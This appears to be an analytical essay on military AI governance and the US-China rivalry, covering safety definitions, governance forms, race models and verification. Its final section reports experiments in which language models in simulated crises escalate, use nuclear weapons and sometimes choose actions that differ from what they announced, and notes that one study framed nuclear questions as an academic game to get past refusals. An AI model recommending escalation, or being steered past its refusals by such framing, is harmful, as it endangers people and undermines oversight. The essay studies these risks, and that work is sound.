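# Global governance of military AI and the US-China race: can norms make the systems safer, and why have they not restrained the rivalry?

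## Military AI, its safety properties and the forms governance can take

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for anything from scheduling repairs and analysing intelligence to advising on targets and guiding weapons. The United States and China lead the world in AI. Both governments see it as a key factor in the future balance of military power, as the Peking University scholar Qi writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026). States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

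A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is written into law. The main questions are whether international norms can make military AI more robust, reliable and safe, and why existing norms have not restrained competition between the United States and China. These questions matter because both countries have nuclear weapons, and a software error on either side could start a conflict that neither government wanted.

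### Three uses

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). One example is the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target. It reportedly carries AI-based targeting and has been widely used in Ukraine, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). Its autonomy in a given attack is hard to confirm, because public information often does not show how far a person took part.

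A weapon can be autonomous without modern AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, homes in on radar signals using simple tracking rules. Critics say the American definition at the UN is so broad that it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

Decision-support software analyses information or recommends an action while a person formally decides. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials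 looked more closely and found the mistake.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays this account from CNN. CNN published it on 18 September 2026 and relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The story is plausible and specific, but it rests on CNN's reporting alone.

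Support to nuclear command covers the warning, planning and communications around a decision to launch. In early warning, for example, software could sift radar and satellite data for signs of a missile attack and alert the officers on duty. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI in this role could produce skewed or even invented analysis, distorting a government's view of the threat. According to the political scientist Horowitz (2026), France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said that they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. But early warning comes before those decisions, and a president who alone may order a launch still depends on the alert.

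All three uses raise the issue of human control, the requirement that people make, or can override, decisions on the use of force. States disagree on what satisfies it, so two governments can sign the same statement on human control and mean different things. Humanitarian campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". The American standard is "appropriate human judgment", which relies on testing, training and sound design and does not require a person to control every use of lethal force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that neither phrase comes with measurable criteria. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) finds that the domestic debate in China puts control by the Communist Party first.

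Human involvement does not by itself ensure safety either. People handled the ship report at every stage. In a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, argues that in many systems the human role is reduced to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene.

### Robustness, reliability and safety

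Defence ministries tend to treat reliability, robustness and security as one property. *The UK's AI Principles* shows that the British ministry, for example, has a single principle called "reliability", under which systems must be "reliable, robust and secure". Engineers distinguish between the three, and the differences determine which problems a norm could fix. Suppose a drone carries a camera and software that identifies tanks, and its developers trained the software on pictures taken in green countryside in summer.

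Then snow changes the vehicles' outlines and their contrast with the ground, and the software starts to miss tanks and to report snow-covered tractors as armour. This is a failure of robustness, which the US standards agency, in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". An enemy can cause the same kind of failure deliberately by painting a misleading pattern on a turret. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the underlying weakness brittleness, meaning that performance can drop quickly outside the training data, even after changes that a person would consider irrelevant. They also describe a less obvious version, in which developers might train a system on many landscapes but field-test it only in temperate Europe. If they keep tuning it to do well there, it can get worse in untested places,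 even though the training data covered them.

Suppose it is summer again and a loose connector occasionally freezes the picture. The software keeps reporting a tank where the last good image showed one. The drone lacks reliability, which NIST defines as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The problem is not robustness, because the surroundings have not changed.

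Faults like this take many test flights to find. If this one occurs on one flight in 200, there is a 78% chance that it won't appear in a trial of 50 flights (0.995 to the power of 50). Testers would need about 600 flights to reduce that chance to 5%.

In the last scene, the connector works and the sky is clear. While patrolling a disputed border during a standoff, the drone correctly identifies a rival's tank behind a ridge. It points a laser at the tank to measure the range, as its specification requires. The tank's crew detect the laser, take it for the start of an attack and open fire. Every component worked as intended, and no test of image recognition would have predicted the result.

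NIST's civilian definition of safety, under which a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment, fits weapons poorly because they are meant to endanger life. For military AI, the workable definition is avoiding unintended harm, including harm from a system that works exactly as specified.

Sisson, an American participant in the same dialogue as Sun, similarly distinguishes AI-driven military crises caused by technical failure from those caused by a government's decision to use a system in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not. Better engineering can deal with the technical failures caused by snow and the loose connector. The border incident comes from a choice about where to send the drone and what to let it do there, which engineers cannot make for a government.

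### Forms of governance, from weakest to strongest

The ranking below follows how much a state binds itself.

| Form | What a state does | Property it can most directly affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | Endorses general principles | None directly |
| Technical standard | Adopts common test methods and pass marks | Robustness, reliability |
| Confidence-building measure | Gives notice, shares information or keeps a line open, without limiting its forces | Safety |
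| Politically binding pledge | Promises a specific act or abstention, without legal force | Safety |
| Treaty with verification | Accepts legal limits and lets others check compliance | Safety, and the other two if the treaty requires testing |

The boundaries between these forms of governance are loose. For example, Horowitz, in *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, counts the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI among confidence-building measures. Their order is also a poor guide to how much each form affects the systems themselves. A modest standard that test ranges follow in practice would probably do more than a treaty to make the drone in the snow safer.

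A declaration does not change software, and at most gives an officer who wants another month of trials a text to cite. A technical standard can change how the trials are run. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose common benchmarks for behaviour, thresholds for performance when the setting changes, and records of failures that appear only after deployment. For the drone, that could mean flights over snow and enough repetitions to expose the connector problem. Each government would test with its own staff and would not have to reveal sensitive details. This makes the proposal easier to accept, but a rival would have to take the results largely on trust. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect a fixed treaty to fall behind the technology, so they propose that a voluntary consortium revise the standards as the technology changes.

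Confidence-building measures help mostly with the border incident. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, describes them as relying on transparency, notification and monitoring to lower the risk of conflict. Colin Kahl, who also replied to Sisson, suggests several for the United States and China. Each would notify the other of exercises with drone swarms, and both would follow a set procedure for contacting each other when an AI-enabled system does something unintended. With such a procedure, commanders on both sides of the border might learn that the laser was a routine measurement before more units joined in. Kahl also suggests exchanging test principles and documentation, though not code, which could also slightly improve robustness and reliability.

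A pledge affects safety by keeping AI out of a particular role. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a pledge does not make AI more accurate in other roles, and it gives neither side a way to verify that the other is complying.

A treaty with verification would add a way to check compliance, but AI is hard to check. According to Kahl, the same AI software, such as a tool for cyberattack, can be present in both civilian and military networks, and an observer can hardly tell whether a drone or satellite runs AI. An inspection thorough enough to find out might expose secrets or weaknesses, so both militaries have reason to refuse it. A treaty could still ban a use, such as autonomous attacks on people, and rely on evidence from the battlefield, but that evidence would arrive after the harm.

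### Safer systems and a slower race

People who call for governance of military AI often want both systems that cause less unintended harm and a slower race to build them. A measure can achieve one without the other. The War on the Rocks article makes this point about the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026, which could work perfectly without slowing the race. It argues that the talks are not arms control because they would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them.

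Success in making systems safer would mean better testing, fewer accidents and clearer communication in a crisis, while success in slowing the race would mean fewer or later deployments. Accidents are the hardest of these to use as evidence because armed forces hide them; the public learned of the ship incident only through anonymous sources. Sisson notes that there is no widely accepted method for estimating the likelihood of an AI-driven military crisis. Test procedures and crisis channels are easier to observe, although a state can formally adopt both and then neglect them.

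The two aims do affect each other. Zeng (2025) argues in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* that a state that wants to be first may shorten the testing of its weapons and deploy them before it understands their effects. The imagined drone might then get 50 test flights instead of 600. If Zeng is right, a slower race would make systems safer.

Safety work may speed up the deployment of military AI rather than slow it, because generals will buy more of the systems they trust. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urges Washington to share good practice in testing and assurance while pursuing military superiority in AI, partly because accidents could turn the public against the technology and slow its adoption.

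Most accounts attribute the race to a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations make another less secure and prompt it to respond in kind. Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) applies the idea to AI and describes Washington and Beijing as each treating the other's technical advances as potential threats. The verification problem Kahl raises makes the dilemma worse, because if neither side can see how much AI the other has fielded, cautious planners will assume it has fielded a lot.

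In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao concludes that any US-China confidence-building measure on AI requires trying to get beyond the dilemma, and that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable way to do it. This is a demanding precondition. The United States and the Soviet Union had very little trust when they set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but they shared a fear of accidental war. That fear may be enough for measures that aim only at safety, but it is a much weaker reason to give up an advantage.

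Zeng's study of Chinese military writing also proposes that the United States could draw China towards safer norms and practices by setting a good example, because Chinese strategists watch American ideas and policies closely and often copy them. This claim still needs testing, and it fails if the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, copies the weapons programmes without the safeguards.

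## What models of rivalry say about safety and agreement

A defence ministry can know that a weapon needs another year of trials and still deploy it, because it fears that a rival will deploy one first. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the ministry stands to gain, how likely an accident is and who would suffer from it. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a state does better by rushing and when an agreement would change that.

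### Two states that can test or rush

Suppose states A and B are each developing an autonomous drone. Each must either finish its tests or rush the drone into service. A state that rushes while its rival tests gains a military advantage worth 4, in arbitrary units, and the rival loses 4. If both rush, the advantages cancel out. Each state that rushes also adds 0.1 to the probability of an accident, such as a clash on a disputed border, in which each side would lose L.

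With L = 30, each state that rushes adds an expected loss of 3 (0.1 × 30) for each side. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| L = 30 | B tests | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests | 0, 0 | −7, 1 |
| A rushes | 1, −7 | −6, −6 |

If B tests, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. If B rushes, A gets −6 by rushing and −7 by testing. Rushing is better for A whatever B does, so it "dominates" testing. The same holds for B, so both rush and end up at −6, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both states know that the drones are under-tested and that the outcome is bad, so misunderstanding does not explain their choice.

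A joint declaration in favour of testing would not help, because it would not change any number in the table. Even if A completely trusted B's promise to test, A would still gain 1 by rushing.

With L = 50, each state that rushes lowers both sides' expected payoffs by 5, more than the advantage of 4. A state that rushes alone gets −1 and its rival gets −9; if both rush, both get −10. Testing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither state needs a treaty. The switch comes at L = 40, where the expected loss from an accident equals the advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar argument about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and concludes that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

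Now suppose that only A comes to believe that L is 50, perhaps after a near miss that it kept secret. A tests, while B still believes L is 30 and rushes. The chance of an accident falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and A expects −9, which is better than the −10 it would expect if it rushed too. But B gains the military advantage. If L is actually 30, A's testing moves A from −6 to −7 and B from −6 to 1.

A would like B to share its belief, since that would raise A's result from −9 to 0. But just telling B probably wouldn't work, because A would want B to test even if A privately believed the figure was 30 and meant to rush. In that case, B's testing would raise A's result from −6 to 1. B therefore has good reason to treat a bare warning as a trick. Records of the near miss would be more convincing, but they might also reveal a weakness to B.

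The game changes again if L is back at 30, the advantage from rushing alone is only 1, and the tester's loss is 6. These numbers fit a state that would gain little from being the only one with the new drone but fears being the only one without it.

| L = 30, smaller gain, larger loss | B tests | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests | 0, 0 | −9, −2 |
| A rushes | −2, −9 | −6, −6 |

A now does best to copy B. If both test or both rush, neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it is close to the security dilemma, since each state rushes only out of fear that the other will. A does better by testing as long as it thinks the chance of B rushing is below 40%; at exactly 40%, both choices are worth −3.6. Exchanging test plans that both sides find credible could be enough to get both to test, even without a penalty for cheating, because a state that expects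 its rival to test gains nothing by rushing.

### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which the number of teams can vary. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

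Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small a team can easily make up for low skill by skipping precautions.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team has a 1 in n chance of winning without the cut, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only adds danger, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when each team sets its safety at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning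 that no team can gain by changing its choice alone.

More rivals therefore mean less safety. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With half the enmity, the risk for two teams falls to zero.

More information usually makes things worse, which is the surprising result of the model. With μ = 2 and full enmity, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

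| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks with safety, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often. Open information is therefore usually more dangerous, but it can be safer than private information if enmity is low and skill matters little. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak winner becomes less likely.

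Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that the highest score always wins and that the winner takes everything. Both assumptions fit most military AI badly. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the first one for a race between two states. It adds a number for "decisiveness", or how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees a win.

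States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the simulation that Emery-Xu and colleagues report, the first effect is stronger when decisiveness is below about 6, so it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Above that level, secrecy is safer. It is never more dangerous for states to be ignorant even of their own capabilities than for each to know only its own, but few real states are that ignorant.

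Similarly, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when states are far apart, the trailing state, if it is not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness in practice. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that they could build one. The United States then spent far more to build it quickly and put less weight on safety.

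Another of their cases is weaker evidence. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. When the country discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The episode shows that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but Emery-Xu and colleagues offer no evidence that the American missiles were less safe as a result.

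*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race that has no finishing line. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Knowledge of how to make the technology safe advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. Once the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can end both firms' profits. The case for slowing down is stronger when the firms are more patient, the danger is greater or safety knowledge advances faster.

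In one equilibrium, tied firms pause when they are slightly beyond what is safe and race when they are far beyond it, probably because each further step adds no more danger than the last, and often less. If armies behave the same way, they should find it easier to agree on restraint early.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 work as showing that hidden capabilities make it harder to maintain a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Over a longer rivalry, a state that can see its rival slow down can slow down too. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role when agreements are possible.

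Most of these results concern information about capability. Under Kahl's proposal to exchange test principles but not code, each rival would mainly learn how careful the other is, which is what matters in the assurance game. Such an exchange should carry less of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

### Whether armies' own interest is enough

One objection is that armies want reliable weapons anyway. An army whose drones cannot recognise tanks in snow may lose battles, so a competent defence ministry should test them without prompting from abroad.

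This argument is right about many failures. When a fault harms the army that owns the system, that army already has a strong reason to fix it, so a norm would add little. But the army has to notice the fault first, and a rare one like the loose connector may show up only in war.

The objection fails for accidents that also harm others. In the first game, with L = 30, a state that rushes gains 4 and expects to lose 3 from accidents. It ignores the 3 that its rival also expects to lose. If it had to bear both losses, it would expect to lose 6 and would test. A self-interested state tests only when L is above 40, but it would test at any L above 20 if it bore both losses.

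Dangerous research has caused harm of this kind before. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that genetic evidence suggests the virus behind the 1977–78 influenza epidemic came from a laboratory. They also extend their model to a race in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then receives only part of the benefit of its spending on safety, so it spends less. The level of safety the states choose falls by as much as 45% when both contribute equally to safety, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its capability.

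States may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume, by analogy with research on military casualties, that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. They find that a democracy chooses less safety against an autocratic rival than against another democracy. In the worked game, by contrast, a state that believes L is 50 keeps testing whatever its rival does, because it can only test or rush. The assumption about autocracies is a guess when applied to AI. Chinese strategists' own writings are the place to learn how they see the danger.

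Wanting reliable weapons is even less help with the imagined border incident, in which the drone did exactly what its owner wanted.

### How talk of a race weakens safety rules

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners when developing a new fighter jet or tank, because losing that race is only slightly worse than winning it. Most military AI, such as software for scheduling repairs or a better target recogniser, is probably more like a new tank than the first atomic bomb. But governments act on what they believe is at stake, and speeches can change those beliefs. A government convinced that such systems are like the bomb will accept more risk than the technology justifies.

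Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this is already happening to AI policy. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must dismantle safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The moratorium did not become law.

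Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, but disputes each supposed benefit of deregulation. He writes that a lead doesn't last because AI spreads quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Deregulation also doesn't reliably speed up innovation, since clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies. And it harms security by removing checks on cyberattacks, bioweapons and, eventually, AI that nobody can control, so both countries become more vulnerable when each drops its rules because the other might.

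His point about short leads matters for the worked game. Suppose the advantage from rushing lasts only months, so a state that rushes gains 1 from it and a state that tests loses 1. With L = 30, a state that rushes alone gets −2. A state that tests against a rusher gets −4, compared with −6 if it rushes as well. Testing is then the better choice whatever the other state does, so the race lasts only as long as governments overestimate the advantage from rushing.

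Rhetoric can do harm without changing how much anyone thinks winning is worth. In the assurance game, a state that puts the chance of its rival rushing at 30% should test, and one that puts it at 50% should rush. A few speeches describing the rival as determined to win no matter what could raise a state's estimate from 30% to 50%.

The argument is weaker for armed forces than for the companies Abiri mainly discusses. A military lead also depends on factories, training and battlefield data, which spread more slowly than software, and a lead of a few months could still decide a short war. It is also hard to tell how much of the opposition to the rules the talk causes. Abiri says the belief survives because it suits technology companies and politicians, so some of them may have opposed the rules anyway and found China a convenient reason.

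### Checking an agreement

When rushing dominates, as in the first game, an agreement to test has to make a state expect to lose more than it gains by cheating. In that game, a state gains 1 by cheating. Suppose the game goes on for many rounds, and a state that catches its rival cheating responds by rushing for two rounds. If both rush in those rounds, the cheater loses 12 in total. A 10% chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating, because the expected loss is 1.2 (0.1 × 12), but a 5% chance is not, because the expected loss is only 0.6.

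Software makes detection difficult. An inspector might watch a drone pass 600 test flights and approve its software, and engineers could load a different version that night. A digital fingerprint of the approved file would reveal the swap only if the inspector could return and read the software running on the deployed drones.

More intrusive inspection would solve this, but states rarely agree to it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if they reveal too much, the inspecting state may do better by attacking or building countermeasures with what it has learned. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much, so the states make no deal.

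In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Both sides would save the cost of arming until one cheated, and the other would learn of it at once and be no worse off than without a deal.

Iraq is their starkest case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction, and Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. But the office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the searches, American officials took this as a sign of guilt, and the 2003 invasion followed. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had been safe for him, he would have had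 no reason to refuse them and there would have been no war. This is hard to prove, but recordings of his meetings show him and his officials discussing the danger inspections posed.

An inspector who examined a military AI targeting system closely enough to confirm that it was well tested would probably also learn how to fool it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers broader evidence from 24 military technologies, comparing how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the versions are hard to tell apart, inspection has to be intrusive, and if the technology is used everywhere, inspection exposes many other secrets. Agreements almost never emerged for technologies with both problems, such as drones and cyber weapons.

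Military AI seems to have both problems, and converting civilian software to military use can be very quick. Vaynman and Volpe say that technology does not determine the outcome and that politics also matters.

Coe and Vaynman suggest some ways to verify compliance without revealing too much. With better sensors, a state can check from outside, as satellites did for missile silos, although satellites cannot detect which software a drone is running. A neutral body could inspect and report only whether a state complied, provided that both sides trusted it not to leak. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators settled on a sensor that identified a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. An equivalent for AI would have to confirm which software a system ran and how it had performed in tests, without exposing the software.

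An agreement can also reward restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. It would also require the leader to help a military rival, which would be hard for Washington or Beijing to accept.

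Some sceptics think arms control faces a bigger obstacle than verification. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, published by an American advocacy think tank, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that China and Russia do not share the American interest in stability because they want to overturn the existing order. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal.

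Coe and Vaynman would reply that good enough monitoring removes the need for trust, even if one side wants to change the international order, because the other would notice cheating and respond. This also counts against Xiao's view that rebuilding basic trust is the only way forward. But AI makes monitoring that good very difficult, and a government that expects to win the race may see no reason to negotiate.

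### Where the numbers come from

The payoffs in all these models are assumptions. In the worked game, raising L from 30 to 50 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a situation that needs no agreement, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and they infer it from how confident officials sounded at the time.

The models also make assumptions about who the players are. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race to build very advanced AI, has two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. It lists the absence of private companies and smaller states among its limitations. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams hostile enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

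Most of the models also treat a state as a single decision-maker. But in the Chinese ship incident, the analyst who trusted a chatbot and the officials who caught the error worked for the same government. A minister who wants a new weapon before an election may also weigh the risk of an accident very differently from the soldiers who would be near it.

Trials and experiments could replace the assumed 0.1 with an estimate of how often an under-tested system fails and how often its operators notice, but they cannot supply other missing numbers, such as how much a border clash would harm each government or how much harm each believes it would suffer.

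## What experiments show about AI systems and the people who use them

A chatbot like the one that wrongly identified the Chinese ship's cargo is easier to test than a weapon. Researchers can put it in an invented crisis hundreds of times and count how often it recommends each action. Several teams have done this with large language models, the software behind chatbots, which learns to write from huge amounts of text. The results help in deciding what a safety rule should test, but they are a poor guide to what Washington or Beijing would do in a crisis.

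### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with eight countries in an imaginary world. In each run, copies of one language model played all eight. Each country could take up to three actions a day for 14 simulated days, besides sending messages. The 27 possible actions ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times.

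They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. Average scores were higher at the end than at the start for every model in every scenario, though most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the scenario with no initial conflict. (Rivera and colleagues call this a 256% increase, but it is 156%.)

Only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario were nuclear strikes, but with almost 600 actions per run, that averaged 1.2 strikes per run. GPT-4 and Claude 2 made none. GPT-4-Base, a version without the training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose a nuclear strike 7% of the time. This suggests that a military would take on much more risk by using a model without such training.

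All five models are long out of date, and no people played the game for comparison. The most important finding for testing is that the runs were erratic. In some, the score jumped by more than half in a single day, so a tester who watched two or three calm runs could easily have missed the danger.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose choice it had replaced.

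Tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Their mildest action was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2 looked like the safest of the three models in open-ended scenarios, where it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the others. In scenarios with a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight against the other models. A tester who tried only open-ended crises would have had no warning of this, and commanders are most likely to rely on software when time is short. Payne cannot be sure that the deadlines caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

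Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose an extreme but lesser action that a simulated accident turned into all-out war. The rival saw only the resulting action and could not know that it was partly a mistake. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely worked as a deterrent, since the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

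### American and Chinese models

Ahead of the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in May 2026, *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek, tend to escalate conflicts. The warning relies on a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that CSIS built with the company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Putting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

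*Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that two Chinese models, Qwen2 and DeepSeek, and two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave significantly more escalatory recommendations than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory, and DeepSeek was less so.

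CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* also reports that DeepSeek did not stand out from the other models on intervention, cooperation or alliances. Every model, including the American ones, gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China.

A follow-up on nuclear decisions is better evidence that models differ by country. According to a CSIS commentary, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios. The two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, recommended nuclear threats around 20% of the time, more often than the other five models, and were the most likely to advise states to acquire nuclear weapons. But two models are a small sample of China's AI, and the commentary gives no rates for the American models.

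Another test of whether models would use nuclear weapons, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), produced different results. Nine models each made one decision in the last round of a game. Only the model's own side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins immediately with no risk of retaliation. The prompt never mentions civilians. Touchent presented the crisis as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. The table shows the share of 30 English-language runs in which each of seven models launched.

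| Model | Country of developer | Losing | Level | Already winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | United States | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 90% | 0% | 0% |

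The Chinese models launched almost every time, but so did GPT-5.2 and Mistral. GPT-5.2 was very cautious in Payne's open-ended games, which suggests that the design of a test can matter more than the nationality of the model.

Qwen was relatively restrained in one study. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) ran six models through simulated crises, most with two rounds. All six took more severe actions in the second round, but the increase was smallest for Qwen 3.5-Plus and largest for Mistral 3.

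These tests don't show that Chinese models are generally more aggressive than American ones. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus in Touchent's game is wider than any gap between the two countries' models. All the tests used off-the-shelf models, which either military might alter before use. Touchent tried prompts in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese but not in Chinese, the language a PLA officer would presumably use.

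Language can strongly affect whether a model launches. Claude Sonnet's launch rate when the sides were level fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese, although the models that nearly always launched in English did so in every language. When Sonnet's side was already winning, its launch rate rose from 40% to 93% after Touchent added an instruction to write out all of the analysis in English. When he asked for the analysis in Japanese instead and left the rest of the English prompt unchanged, the rate was 37%.

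### Experts and models in the same game

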